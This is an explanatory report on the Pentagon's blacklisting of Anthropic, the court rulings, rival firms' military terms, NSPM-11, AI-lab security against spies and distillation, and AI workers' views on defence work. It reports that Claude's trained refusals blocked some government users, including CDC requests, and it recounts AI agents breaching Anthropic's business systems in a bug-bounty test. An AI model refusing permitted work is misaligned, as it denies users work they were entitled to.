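Lin's August ruling rested on three main grounds, the first of which was the wording of section 3252. Lin read the section as showing that Congress was concerned with hidden sabotage, such as malicious code from a foreign intelligence service, not with a company openly insisting on a contract term.

The facts about the software supported this. The government first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change it mid-operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. The government's lawyers then argued that the real danger was a "poisoned" future version. But the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version and decide whether to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner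 workings are hard to inspect.

The second ground was free speech. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's assessment included the company's behaviour in the press as part of the risk. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. Lin also noted that the Pentagon's security agency had earlier given the firm a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the same two limits were in force.

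The third was procedure. The Pentagon gave Anthropic no chance to respond before acting, and it did not explain to Congress which milder measures it had considered. The Pentagon's own regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael, the official negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. He said his office had taken over such work for AI, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation.

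The government did not defend Hegseth's order that military contractors end all business with Anthropic, because no law authorised it. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and found that some agencies had taken only temporary steps. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

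In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Much of the case depended on two ordinary words. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant it, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a trade association of technology firms that supported Anthropic in court. On this reading the argument has four steps:

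1. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do when it trains each version.
2. Training can make Claude refuse a task, which denies the user that function.
3. The 2018 act covers "any person" who might manipulate a product in this way.
4. Anthropic is therefore a possible supply chain risk, even if its intentions are good.

The definition depends, in the majority's words, on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority answered the argument about a kill switch on the same basis. Even if Anthropic could not touch an installed model, the Pentagon would need newer versions and could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). One known example is weak evidence about military use.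 In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

The majority accepted that Anthropic's views on AI safety were protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of those views. The judges also held that any failure to give advance notice had done no harm. Bot Mutiny recounts that Anthropic received the Pentagon's reasons on 19 March and replied, and that Hegseth declined on 3 June to change his mind. The majority also allowed him to exclude Claude completely without first studying how each contractor used it.

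Henderson read the same definition differently. The act lists "manipulate" after both "sabotage" and maliciously adding an unwanted function. Lawyers often interpret a general word by the words listed with it, and here those words describe hostile conduct. Henderson concluded that the act covers deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that any firm replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

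### Which reading is better?

The majority's reading has an advantage, because a military planner cares whether a system will work and may not care why it failed, since a well-meant refusal could lead to as many deaths as sabotage. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-restricted models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

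But this reading would let the secretary designate almost any supplier of frontier AI and choose which to spare, because all of them train models to refuse some requests and most attach terms to their products. Henderson's reading would still leave the Pentagon its ordinary powers to deal with unsuitable suppliers. It can decline to buy, end a contract or require a feature, so it hardly needed the 2018 act if it simply wanted different terms.

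Kevin Frazier makes a related criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026). He argues that the judges relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words point to a narrower set of threats.

The two courts do not flatly contradict each other on the statutes, which are worded differently, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. They disagree about motive, and the sequence of events does not settle who is right. Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the contract term and publicly criticised the government, so an official could have been reacting to either. Hegseth's ultimatum two days earlier supports the majority's view, since he tied the designation to the contract term and did not ask for silence. The size of the punishment supports Lin's view, because an official who only wanted a reliable product had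 no need to ban military suppliers from using Claude for unrelated work, such as a boot supplier's accounts.

### What has happened since

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, excused the lack of notice too easily and ignored evidence of retaliation. It also complained that an American company had received less protection than foreign groups accused of terrorism, which in earlier cases could normally respond before the government listed them.

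Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, was among those who supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case. Morse relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. This is a small sample, and it does not show how often the court turned down similar requests.

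For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the systems contractors run for it. Trump's order to other agencies and Hegseth's wider boycott have no legal force while Lin's ruling stands. The government has not treated Anthropic as dangerous in every setting. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using the model.

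### What OpenAI and Google agreed

OpenAI said its 27 February agreement protected the same principles Anthropic had defended. It published part of the text and, after criticism, added stronger wording on surveillance a few days later. In April, Google signed an agreement for classified work, and its terms are known only from an unverified press report.

| | Anthropic's former terms | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
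|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Uses the policy allows | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data | Model "not intended" for mass surveillance without suitable human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Model may not direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Model "not intended" for them without suitable human oversight |
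| Safety filters | Anthropic trains the model; the Pentagon decides whether to install it | OpenAI keeps control | Google must help change them at the government's request |

OpenAI's clause on weapons is weaker than it first appears, because it permits any autonomous weapon that Pentagon policy permits. That policy requires people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban weapons that select their own targets. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so a later defence secretary could not widen the permission by rewriting the policy. That protection is useful, but it also preserves the gaps in the old rules.

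The surveillance clause is stronger. It mentions purchased data, which addresses Anthropic's concern about records that agencies can lawfully buy. But it forbids only intentional surveillance. An agency that searched foreign messages and collected many Americans' replies could say that it had not intended to surveil them. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, could not use its services without a further agreement. OpenAI signed another agreement in May for classified networks, but the Pentagon has not published the text, so outsiders cannot tell which of the earlier protections it contains.

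Google's reported wording is the hardest to enforce. A statement that a product is "not intended" for a use describes an expectation, which a court might not treat as a ban. The agreement also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful military decisions. Google's lawyers could still object that an operation was unlawful, but only if they knew about it.

OpenAI has more practical control than Anthropic had because it provides its models through the cloud, runs its own filters and has staff with security clearances who can follow how the system is used. Anthropic had a firmer promise but almost no means of checking that it was kept. A Pentagon lawyer might reasonably find OpenAI's arrangement more intrusive, which makes it harder to explain the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic by fear of outside interference alone.

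OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke its promises. That remedy is severe and slow, because the company would have to prove a breach that might be classified, give up the customer and risk the label that Anthropic received. A citizen under surveillance would have no claim under the contract, because normally only the parties can enforce it.

### The June memorandum

NSPM-11 turned part of the Pentagon's position into general policy. Under Section 2(c), no supplier may disable or alter a system in use without the agency's approval.

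This rule addresses the danger that Michael first described, a company switching off its model in the middle of a war. It uses a contract term that applies to every supplier, and the Pentagon could have asked Anthropic to accept one in February. Anthropic would have given up little, because it already could not change an installed model. The rule would do less about the D.C. Circuit's concern that a firm might train unwelcome limits into the next version. To guard against that, an agency has to test the new version and keep the old one until it is satisfied.

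Section 2(c) may affect OpenAI more. A firm that runs its model in the cloud can tighten a filter overnight. If the new filter blocks a request from an officer who relies on the model, the firm has altered a system in use. Agencies will probably want to approve such changes in advance, which would reduce the control that OpenAI has presented as its main safeguard. The same rule could prevent a firm from cutting off access immediately after a breach, even if the contract lets it withdraw eventually.

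Suppliers that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies can lose their contracts under section 3(b). Secretly disabling a system would clearly count as acting against a policy, but refusing to renew a contract without a limit on surveillance might not, since the memorandum itself forbids unlawful surveillance. Officials decide such cases, and a cautious supplier may drop a limit before they rule on it, for fear of losing its contracts.

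Officials also decide whether to follow the memorandum's own restraints, because courts cannot enforce them. A firm that relied on the president's promise and gave up its surveillance clause could not sue if an agency ignored that promise.

### The case for elected government

Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but nobody elected Amodei. The D.C. Circuit majority put this in constitutional terms, holding that it is "the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. He agreed with Lin, though, that officials cannot end a court's review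 merely by mentioning national security.

The argument is persuasive about who should command an operation. An officer needs to know in advance what a system will do, and planning would be difficult if suppliers set different limits on its use. If every capable firm imposed the same ban, a few executives could in effect set defence policy.

It gives much less support to the designation, because an elected government can stop buying from a company without having the power to punish it. In February 2026 the Pentagon had other suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help it switch to one of them. Anthropic and Lin both accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

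### The case for suppliers

A developer knows things about its model that a customer may not. If Anthropic's tests showed that Claude made serious mistakes when choosing targets, a ban on that use was a safety limit, like the load limit an engineer sets for a bridge. Companies are also generally free to decline work, so a firm that may refuse to build a weapon can reasonably ask to sell its model only for other purposes.

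This reasoning fits autonomous weapons better than surveillance. Anthropic's engineers can explain what surveillance technology would make possible, but they have no special authority on how much privacy Americans should have. The reasoning also depends on the firm being candid and consistent, and commercial pressure works against both. Google gave up its weapons pledge after seven years, and no outside body could have stopped it.

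If one firm refuses a use, the military can usually buy from another, so a single refusal rarely prevents that use. It may still influence what competitors ask for. OpenAI negotiated limits on the same two subjects as Anthropic, and added its clause on purchased data while the public was comparing the two firms' terms.

### The case for Congress

An "any lawful use" clause protects people only as far as the law does. In their brief supporting Anthropic, ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, argued that existing law is inadequate for what AI can do with the enormous amounts of personal data held by the Pentagon and other agencies. If they are right, the February dispute was over a gap in the law. Hegseth could promise to obey the law and Anthropic could refuse to sell, but only Congress could close the gap.

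A statute would bind every agency and supplier equally, so a cautious firm would not lose business to a less cautious one. It would survive a change of defence secretary or chief executive. Congress could also have someone other than the supplier, such as an inspector general with access to classified systems, check compliance, and could require reports to its intelligence committees.

Legislation has drawbacks too. Congress moves slowly, and a definition of autonomous weapons written for today's models could soon ban harmless systems or miss dangerous ones. Members may also prefer to leave a difficult choice to the president. A law could avoid some of these problems by regulating decisions without defining the technology. For example, it could require a named officer to approve each attack on people, or require a warrant before an agency used AI to build a profile of an American from purchased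 records. Through the "any lawful use" clause, those limits would then apply to every contract, including Google's, without any firm having to ask for them.

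## How are AI firms guarded against spies and insiders?

Contracts and laws on military use bind only those who obtained a model legally, so a foreign agency that stole a copy could ignore them. The firms that have to prevent such theft are commercial businesses with millions of customers, and most grew without having to worry much about intelligence services.

### What a rival would want

The weights are the most obvious target, because a thief who copied them would have the whole model. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) calls them a developer's "crown jewels". A firm can't simply lock them away, because computers in several data centres need copies to answer customers, and engineers need access to those computers to repair and update them. Each copy and each engineer with access gives a thief another possible way in.

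Training methods may be worth more to a rival that already has chips and good engineers, because it could use them to improve its own models. They are also harder to guard, because a valuable finding about how to select training data may fit in a sentence, and a researcher who changes jobs will still remember it. California, where several leading firms are based, doesn't let most employers stop their staff from joining a competitor.

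A spy might also look for release dates, government contracts and security flaws the firm has not yet fixed. This information is scattered through emails, calendars and sales software that hundreds of people use. In late 2026 a spy who learned the details of the unpublished cryptographic weaknesses could have exploited them without stealing any model.

Customer data can be just as useful to an intelligence service. An engineer at a weapons company who asks a chatbot for help may reveal what the company is designing. Social media provides a precedent. In *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, the Justice Department alleged that two Twitter employees gave Saudi officials private information about users, including critics of the Saudi government. A jury convicted one of them, Abouammo, in August 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent, among other charges. The other left the United States before prosecutors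 charged him.

CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* cites FBI warnings that China and other states are targeting AI firms, and says that OpenAI has reported intrusions aimed at details of its model designs.

### RAND's five security levels

Firms and officials used to have no common way to say how secure a model was. Nevo and colleagues proposed a scale that grades a firm's defences by the strongest attacker they would probably stop:

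| Level | Attacker the firm should be able to stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
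| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security company Irregular, summarises a RAND report that identified 38 kinds of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the report. The gaps between levels of attacker are very uneven. An attacker at level 5 may spend a hundred times as much as one at level 4, and the RAND team thought a firm would probably need government help to withstand a level 5 attacker.

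In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said there was no public information on which level any firm had reached. The speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, and that the most advanced might have begun some work on level 4. This is one person's impression, but it fits Wildeford and Delaney's 2025 judgement that China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to.

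The firms' own statements are less specific. In February 2025 Google DeepMind adopted RAND's levels as goals for future models with dangerous abilities, which does not show how secure its models are now. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protection for its most capable model under its own scale. This was meant to stop most attackers outside governments, but Anthropic openly excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard, and they are one of the threats a rival state is most likely to use.

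One of Anthropic's measures was to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would take up 1,000 gigabytes. If only 10 gigabytes a day can leave without setting off an alarm, a thief would need 100 days to copy the model, so the firm has that long to notice. The limit doesn't protect secrets that take up little data, such as a training method that fits on one page.

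### Distillation

A rival can also use distillation to gain some of a model's abilities without breaking in. The developer of a new model, the "student", sends an existing model, the "teacher", a large number of questions and saves the replies. It then adjusts the student's weights to make the same replies more likely. AI firms routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run.

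It becomes a security problem when a competitor does it without permission. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) identifies this as one of the concerns behind NSPM-11.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities, including those its developer trained it to withhold. A rival that distils the model gets an imitation, which is usually good only at the kinds of task covered by the questions it asked the original. The rival also needs a decent model to start from and enough chips to train it. Copying weights without permission is likely to be a crime, whereas a distiller may only have broken the terms of service. An amendment to the annual defence bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks (Congressional Record, 2026) lists both as forms of "unauthorized access", in separate clauses.

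A firm can protect its weights by limiting who has access to them, but it can't sell a model without giving customers answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily exceed, so Anthropic could detect the campaign only by looking for patterns across many accounts. Stricter checks of that kind also inconvenience honest customers.

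A distiller blocked by one firm can move to another, so firms have good reason to warn each other, but they may worry that sharing information with competitors would violate antitrust law. The Schiff–Banks amendment would exempt such sharing from antitrust law if it is done in good faith and only for AI security. It would also let firms agree to delay a model for security reasons if they told the attorney general first. The Senate received the amendment in July 2026 and set it aside for possible later consideration.

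### Known cases

The clearest conviction so far is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer and Chinese citizen, whom a jury found guilty of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The Justice Department had announced charges against him in March 2024 for moving trade secrets to a personal account while secretly working with AI companies based in China. The secrets concerned the chips and software that Google uses to train AI, not model weights.

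The case of the OpenAI engineer is unresolved. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a hidden recording device in an executive meeting room. It traced the device to an employee, partly with the help of its own models, and told the FBI, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Agents arrested the employee, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, on 9 October. OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

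Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November to one charge of intercepting spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on Wall Street Journal reporting. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets. They say his computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from September, many of which may include trade secrets. If they are right, the recording went on for weeks before anyone noticed.

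Alfozan's alleged link to the Saudi state is disputed. Prosecutors say the Saudi government paid for the family's one-way tickets home, and that a Saudi military officer later rebooked flights for Alfozan's wife and son. The defence says the officer is a relative by marriage and that the wife left because of her visa. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay any bail, which the judge, Alex Tse, found "problematic". However, a consulate may make such an offer to help a citizen who was not employed as a spy.

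Tse at first kept Alfozan in jail. When the defence later asked for his release, prosecutors objected in writing that the defence was assuming, without support, that their investigation was complete. Tse granted release on 24 November, on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026).

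The intrusion at Anthropic was a test by outsiders, and no charges have been reported. The testers were researchers at Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools and was founded by former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team. They were taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people to report security flaws. Their AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software in under 12 hours (also reported in Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The agents reached meeting notes, salary details and staff messages about advanced models.

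The two companies disagree about what the breach proves. Cathedral called it a warning to American business. Anthropic said that Cathedral had exaggerated the danger to national security, broken some of the programme's rules and not fully disclosed what it did. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), relaying the Washington Post, reports that Anthropic also said the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The researchers did not reach the weights, the code of Anthropic's AI systems or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

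Cathedral sells protection against this sort of attack, so it gains from making the result sound alarming. But Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the report for the Post, agreed that the problems were significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better. The test shows that a firm can guard its weights fairly well and still expose its plans, along with details of staff pay that a foreign agency could use to choose whom to approach. It doesn't show that the weights were easy to steal.

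### What the government offers, and what it may demand

In section 4(c) of NSPM-11, the White House told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form security partnerships with "willing" companies by 3 October 2026. The partnerships may include:

- intelligence about who is trying to break in
- joint exercises in which specialists attack a firm's AI systems to find weaknesses
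- help with vetting staff
- joint research that companies could not do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support like that which defence contractors receive

Intelligence is probably the most valuable item, because a company cannot intercept a foreign agency's messages to learn that it is a target. Section 4(c) only lists what partnerships "may" include, so a firm has no right to any of this help, and neither side has to announce an agreement. A drawback of accepting help is that the NSA would learn a great deal about the defences of companies whose products it uses and whose cryptography research it reportedly wants to restrict.

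Congress is considering compulsory reports. The Banks–Gillibrand bill for firms with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more is called the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. According to Vincent, firms that also meet some further conditions would have to:

1. describe their security measures and say who has access to model weights and training
2. report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovering it
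3. report serious weaknesses or worrying behaviour in a model within seven days of finding that the problem is "material"
4. certify at least every 90 days that the information is still accurate and complete

The bill was a proposal in October 2026, and no vote had been reported by early December. If it passed, the Pentagon would have 180 days to write the detailed rules.

A firm would have to report a theft within 72 hours of discovering it. It would have seven days to report a weakness in a model, but they would begin only when the firm discovers that the weakness is material, so a slow internal review could delay the report by weeks. The Pentagon's rules could prevent this by also setting a deadline that runs from the day someone first notices the problem.

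A bigger gap is that the duty applies only to firms that sell to the Pentagon. A firm that left the defence market, or that the Pentagon excluded, could fall outside the law even though thieves would want its model weights just as much. A law based on what a model can do would still cover that firm.

In June, Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, offered a milder measure in the House. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026) would have the defence secretary issue guidance on vetting, access controls and monitoring, but contractors would not have to follow it. The amendment has no dollar threshold, so small contractors would get the guidance too.

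### What this means for staff

Most employees of AI firms don't need a government clearance, but their employers may still investigate them. If a firm hires an outside company to check an applicant's background, federal law requires the applicant's consent. The firm must also show the applicant the report before rejecting them because of it. Most private employers cannot legally use lie detectors.

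Government help with vetting could weaken these protections. A person refused a clearance can normally see the reasons and appeal. If an agency privately told a firm that an applicant was a risk, the firm might choose someone else, and the applicant would never learn why. Agencies could reduce this danger by sharing only information they are willing to let the applicant answer.

Vetting at hiring also has limits, because someone who is honest on the first day may accept money or give in to a threat two years later. Security specialists therefore put more weight on dividing access. Suppose each employee independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of agreeing to help a foreign service. If 1,000 employees can copy the weights, the chance that at least one will agree in a given year is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. If only 50 can, the chance falls to about 2.5%. If any copying also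 needs approval from a second person in that group, a spy service has to recruit two of the 50, and the chance of that is about 0.03%.

Restricting what employees can access slows their work. A researcher who can't look at a colleague's code may repeat a failed experiment, and someone who notices odd behaviour in a model may not have permission to investigate it.

Firms also monitor staff. Software can record who opens which files and alert the security team to anything unusual, but most of the people it flags will be innocent. If five of a firm's 5,000 employees are spies, and the software catches four of them but also flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 54 people, 50 of whom are innocent. An alert is therefore a poor reason to dismiss someone, though it does justify a closer look.

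US export rules also restrict foreign staff. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California counts as exporting it to that person's country, and the employer may need a licence. Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are exempt. A Chinese citizen with a green card can therefore often do work without the export licence that a colleague on a temporary visa would require, although neither could get an ordinary security clearance. Since the government dropped its general control on model weights in May 2025, most of these restrictions at AI firms have concerned items such as advanced chips. But the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed that officials can extend them to a particular model at short notice.

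### Discrimination and lost talent

A single insider could hand over something that cost billions of dollars to make, and the firm could never get it back. A foreign government can also put pressure on an employee's relatives. A firm would be negligent to ignore either risk.

A ban based on nationality is still a crude response. It would miss spies who are American citizens, as Abouammo was in the Twitter case. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 employees in the earlier example are foreign, and so are three of the five spies. Dismissing all 1,000 would remove 997 innocent people and leave two spies in place, while limiting access to the weights protects against all five.

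The firms would also lose people who are very hard to replace. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 about 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. If an American firm turned away a Chinese researcher, that person could work for a competitor in Beijing instead, which would also harm American security.

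Much discrimination of this kind is already illegal. Employers generally may not reject people because of their national origin, or favour citizens over permanent residents, unless a law or government contract requires it. Firms can break these rules by being too cautious. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department findings that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizens. Jackson's amendment points towards a better approach, as it would base security measures on how sensitive a person's access is. A firm that followed it would check a Canadian and an American equally closely if both could copy the weights.

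### Whistleblowing

Monitoring software can't easily tell a spy from a whistleblower. Both may open files unrelated to their usual work, save copies and contact someone outside the firm. An employee who suspects that a model is unsafe, or that the military is misusing it, may keep quiet if every search leaves a record.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's departure from OpenAI in 2024 shows how punishing a leak can be confused with punishing a complaint about security. Aschenbrenner says he warned the board that the firm's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and that the firm later dismissed him for sharing an internal document with outside researchers. OpenAI said the warning was not the reason. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but an employee who heard the story might well decide not to complain about security.

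A person who confidentially tells a government official or a lawyer about a suspected crime is not liable for revealing a trade secret in doing so. Employees of defence contractors are also protected if they report a legal violation or a serious danger connected with the contract. Since January 2026, California has protected some staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. None of these laws gives employees a general right to go to the press, and classified information has separate, stricter rules.

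The Banks–Gillibrand bill could make whistleblowing easier by requiring firms to certify their security measures every 90 days. An employee who thinks security is poor could then show that a particular statement was false, whereas today they can offer only an opinion. The employee's report would still go to the Pentagon, which may not welcome bad news about a model it relies on. An inspector general would be a safer recipient, and firms could let staff contact one without the security team seeing the message.

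## What do AI workers think of defence work, and can they change it?

Whistleblower laws protect staff who report a crime or a serious danger. They do little for an engineer who doesn't want to work for the military, because selling AI to the Pentagon is legal. That engineer can try to persuade the company, refuse an assignment or leave. The chance of success depends partly on how many colleagues agree, and nobody has measured that number well.

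### The surveys of 2020 and 2021

In spring 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills who worked for AI companies in six American cities, and 160 replied (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*). Of the 140 who answered the main question, 38% felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Pentagon, nearly 40% were neutral and just under a quarter were negative.

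In an experiment within the survey, each respondent read about one of five imaginary Pentagon contracts that their employer might bid for, and said whether they would work on it. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 18 (86%) were willing. Of the 19 who read about augmented reality headsets for American soldiers in battle, eight (42%) were. These groups were tiny, but the overall difference between humanitarian and battlefield projects was too large to put down to chance.

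When asked what they would do if their employer made the bid, respondents most often said they would express interest in joining the project (36%), do nothing (24%) or avoid working on it (20%). Very few said they would resign or protest in public.

RAND surveyed software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021, and published the results in *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*. The 1,178 responses came from staff of large Silicon Valley companies, staff of defence contractors, and graduates of leading computer science departments. Two Pentagon offices paid for the work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*.

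RAND asked people how comfortable they were with various military uses of AI, whereas CSET had asked what people would work on themselves. Someone may be comfortable with the Army using a targeting system and still not want to build one. Most of RAND's respondents accepted a wide range of uses, including auditing payments and organising supplies, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, according to CSET's later comparison of the two surveys. *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* (Edwards, 2022) reported that at least a third of the respondents from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses in general.

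### What a low response rate allows

Only 4% of the people CSET invited replied, and the other 96% might think differently. If a share r of those invited reply, and a share p of the replies are positive, then the true share of everyone invited who feel positive is between r × p, if none of the people who didn't reply feel positive, and r × p + (1 − r), if all of them do.

In CSET's survey, 4% of those invited responded and 38% of respondents were positive, so the share of positive people among everyone invited could be anywhere from 1.5% to 97.5%. CSET's later comparison describes the survey as a 2019 study with 164 responses and a response rate of 1.4%, which would widen the range to about 0.5% to 99%. The original report is the better source because it describes each round of emails. The 2019 date may come from two focus groups that CSET held late that year. RAND's response rate was 1.1%,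 so although its figure was 71%, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 0.8% to 99.7%.

These are the limits of what is possible, and the true share is very unlikely to be near either. Milder assumptions give a more informative range. If people who felt positive about defence work were twice as likely as everyone else to answer CSET's survey, their true share would be about 23%. If they were half as likely, it would be about 55%. Either is quite plausible, and the two would give a manager very different impressions of the workforce.

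CSET tested for this bias by removing the words "defense" and "security" from some of its invitations. The response rate hardly changed, which suggests that the subject didn't deter people from replying. The test can't show whether those who replied held typical views. That problem affects the experiment less, because all its groups came from the same pool of people willing to answer. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that a project's purpose matters to such people, but not of how many AI workers would refuse a battlefield contract.

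### Newer evidence

Both surveys predate ChatGPT, the war in Iran and the Pentagon's classified agreements with AI firms. There appears to be no public survey of AI workers' views on defence from 2025 or 2026.

The nearest substitute is *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Of the 90 who were recent graduates or in their final year, 48% had no concern about the military using their work and 30% were concerned or strongly concerned. Men were more likely than others to have no concern (58% compared with 30%). The sample is small and the respondents chose to take part, so the percentages are only a rough guide even to students' views.

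The respondents also guessed that only 17% of other people in their field shared the concern. If AI workers make the same mistake, some will stay silent because they believe they are almost alone. A petition with a public count of signatures can correct that belief, which may be one reason such petitions sometimes grow quickly.

Concern did not always affect where the students applied. On average, they ranked pay first and ethics last among six considerations. Of those who had applied to a company linked to a practice that concerned them, 55% said that learning of the link made them less likely to apply for jobs there. Others said they badly needed work, or that the company would hire someone else.

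### Employees who want the work

Staff who favour defence work are less visible than those who oppose it, because they have had little to protest about since their employers returned to the defence market. CSET's survey gives the best account of their reasons. CSET asked respondents for the most convincing reason to work on a Pentagon project, and about 65% mentioned doing good, most often for their country. One wrote of "helping protect my country and its citizens". About 40% mentioned research, including access to money, data and equipment that few companies have, and some gave both reasons.

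Supporters and opponents also respond to different factors. A growing foreign threat would make 40% of positive respondents more willing to work on a Pentagon project, but only 9% of negative respondents. An administrative or non-combat project would make 45% of negative respondents more willing, and 25% of positive respondents. Talk of competition with China will therefore mostly appeal to people who already agree. A firm that wants to reassure its critics would do better to limit the kinds of projects they have to work on.

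People who had worked on a Pentagon project were more positive than those who had not. The experience may have changed their minds, or people who already disliked such work may have avoided it.

Many engineers who object to particular weapons still support the armed forces. More than three-quarters of each group in RAND's survey saw China and Russia as serious threats, and nearly 90% of participants thought force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies from attack. Fewer than 2% of the Silicon Valley respondents had served in the military, compared with almost 20% at defence contractors.

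Some of the students surveyed in 2026 were enthusiastic about defence work. One said it would be "an honor to serve my country through my work". Abdalla and colleagues found such views more common and more strongly held among American students than Canadian ones.

### Google and Project Maven in 2018

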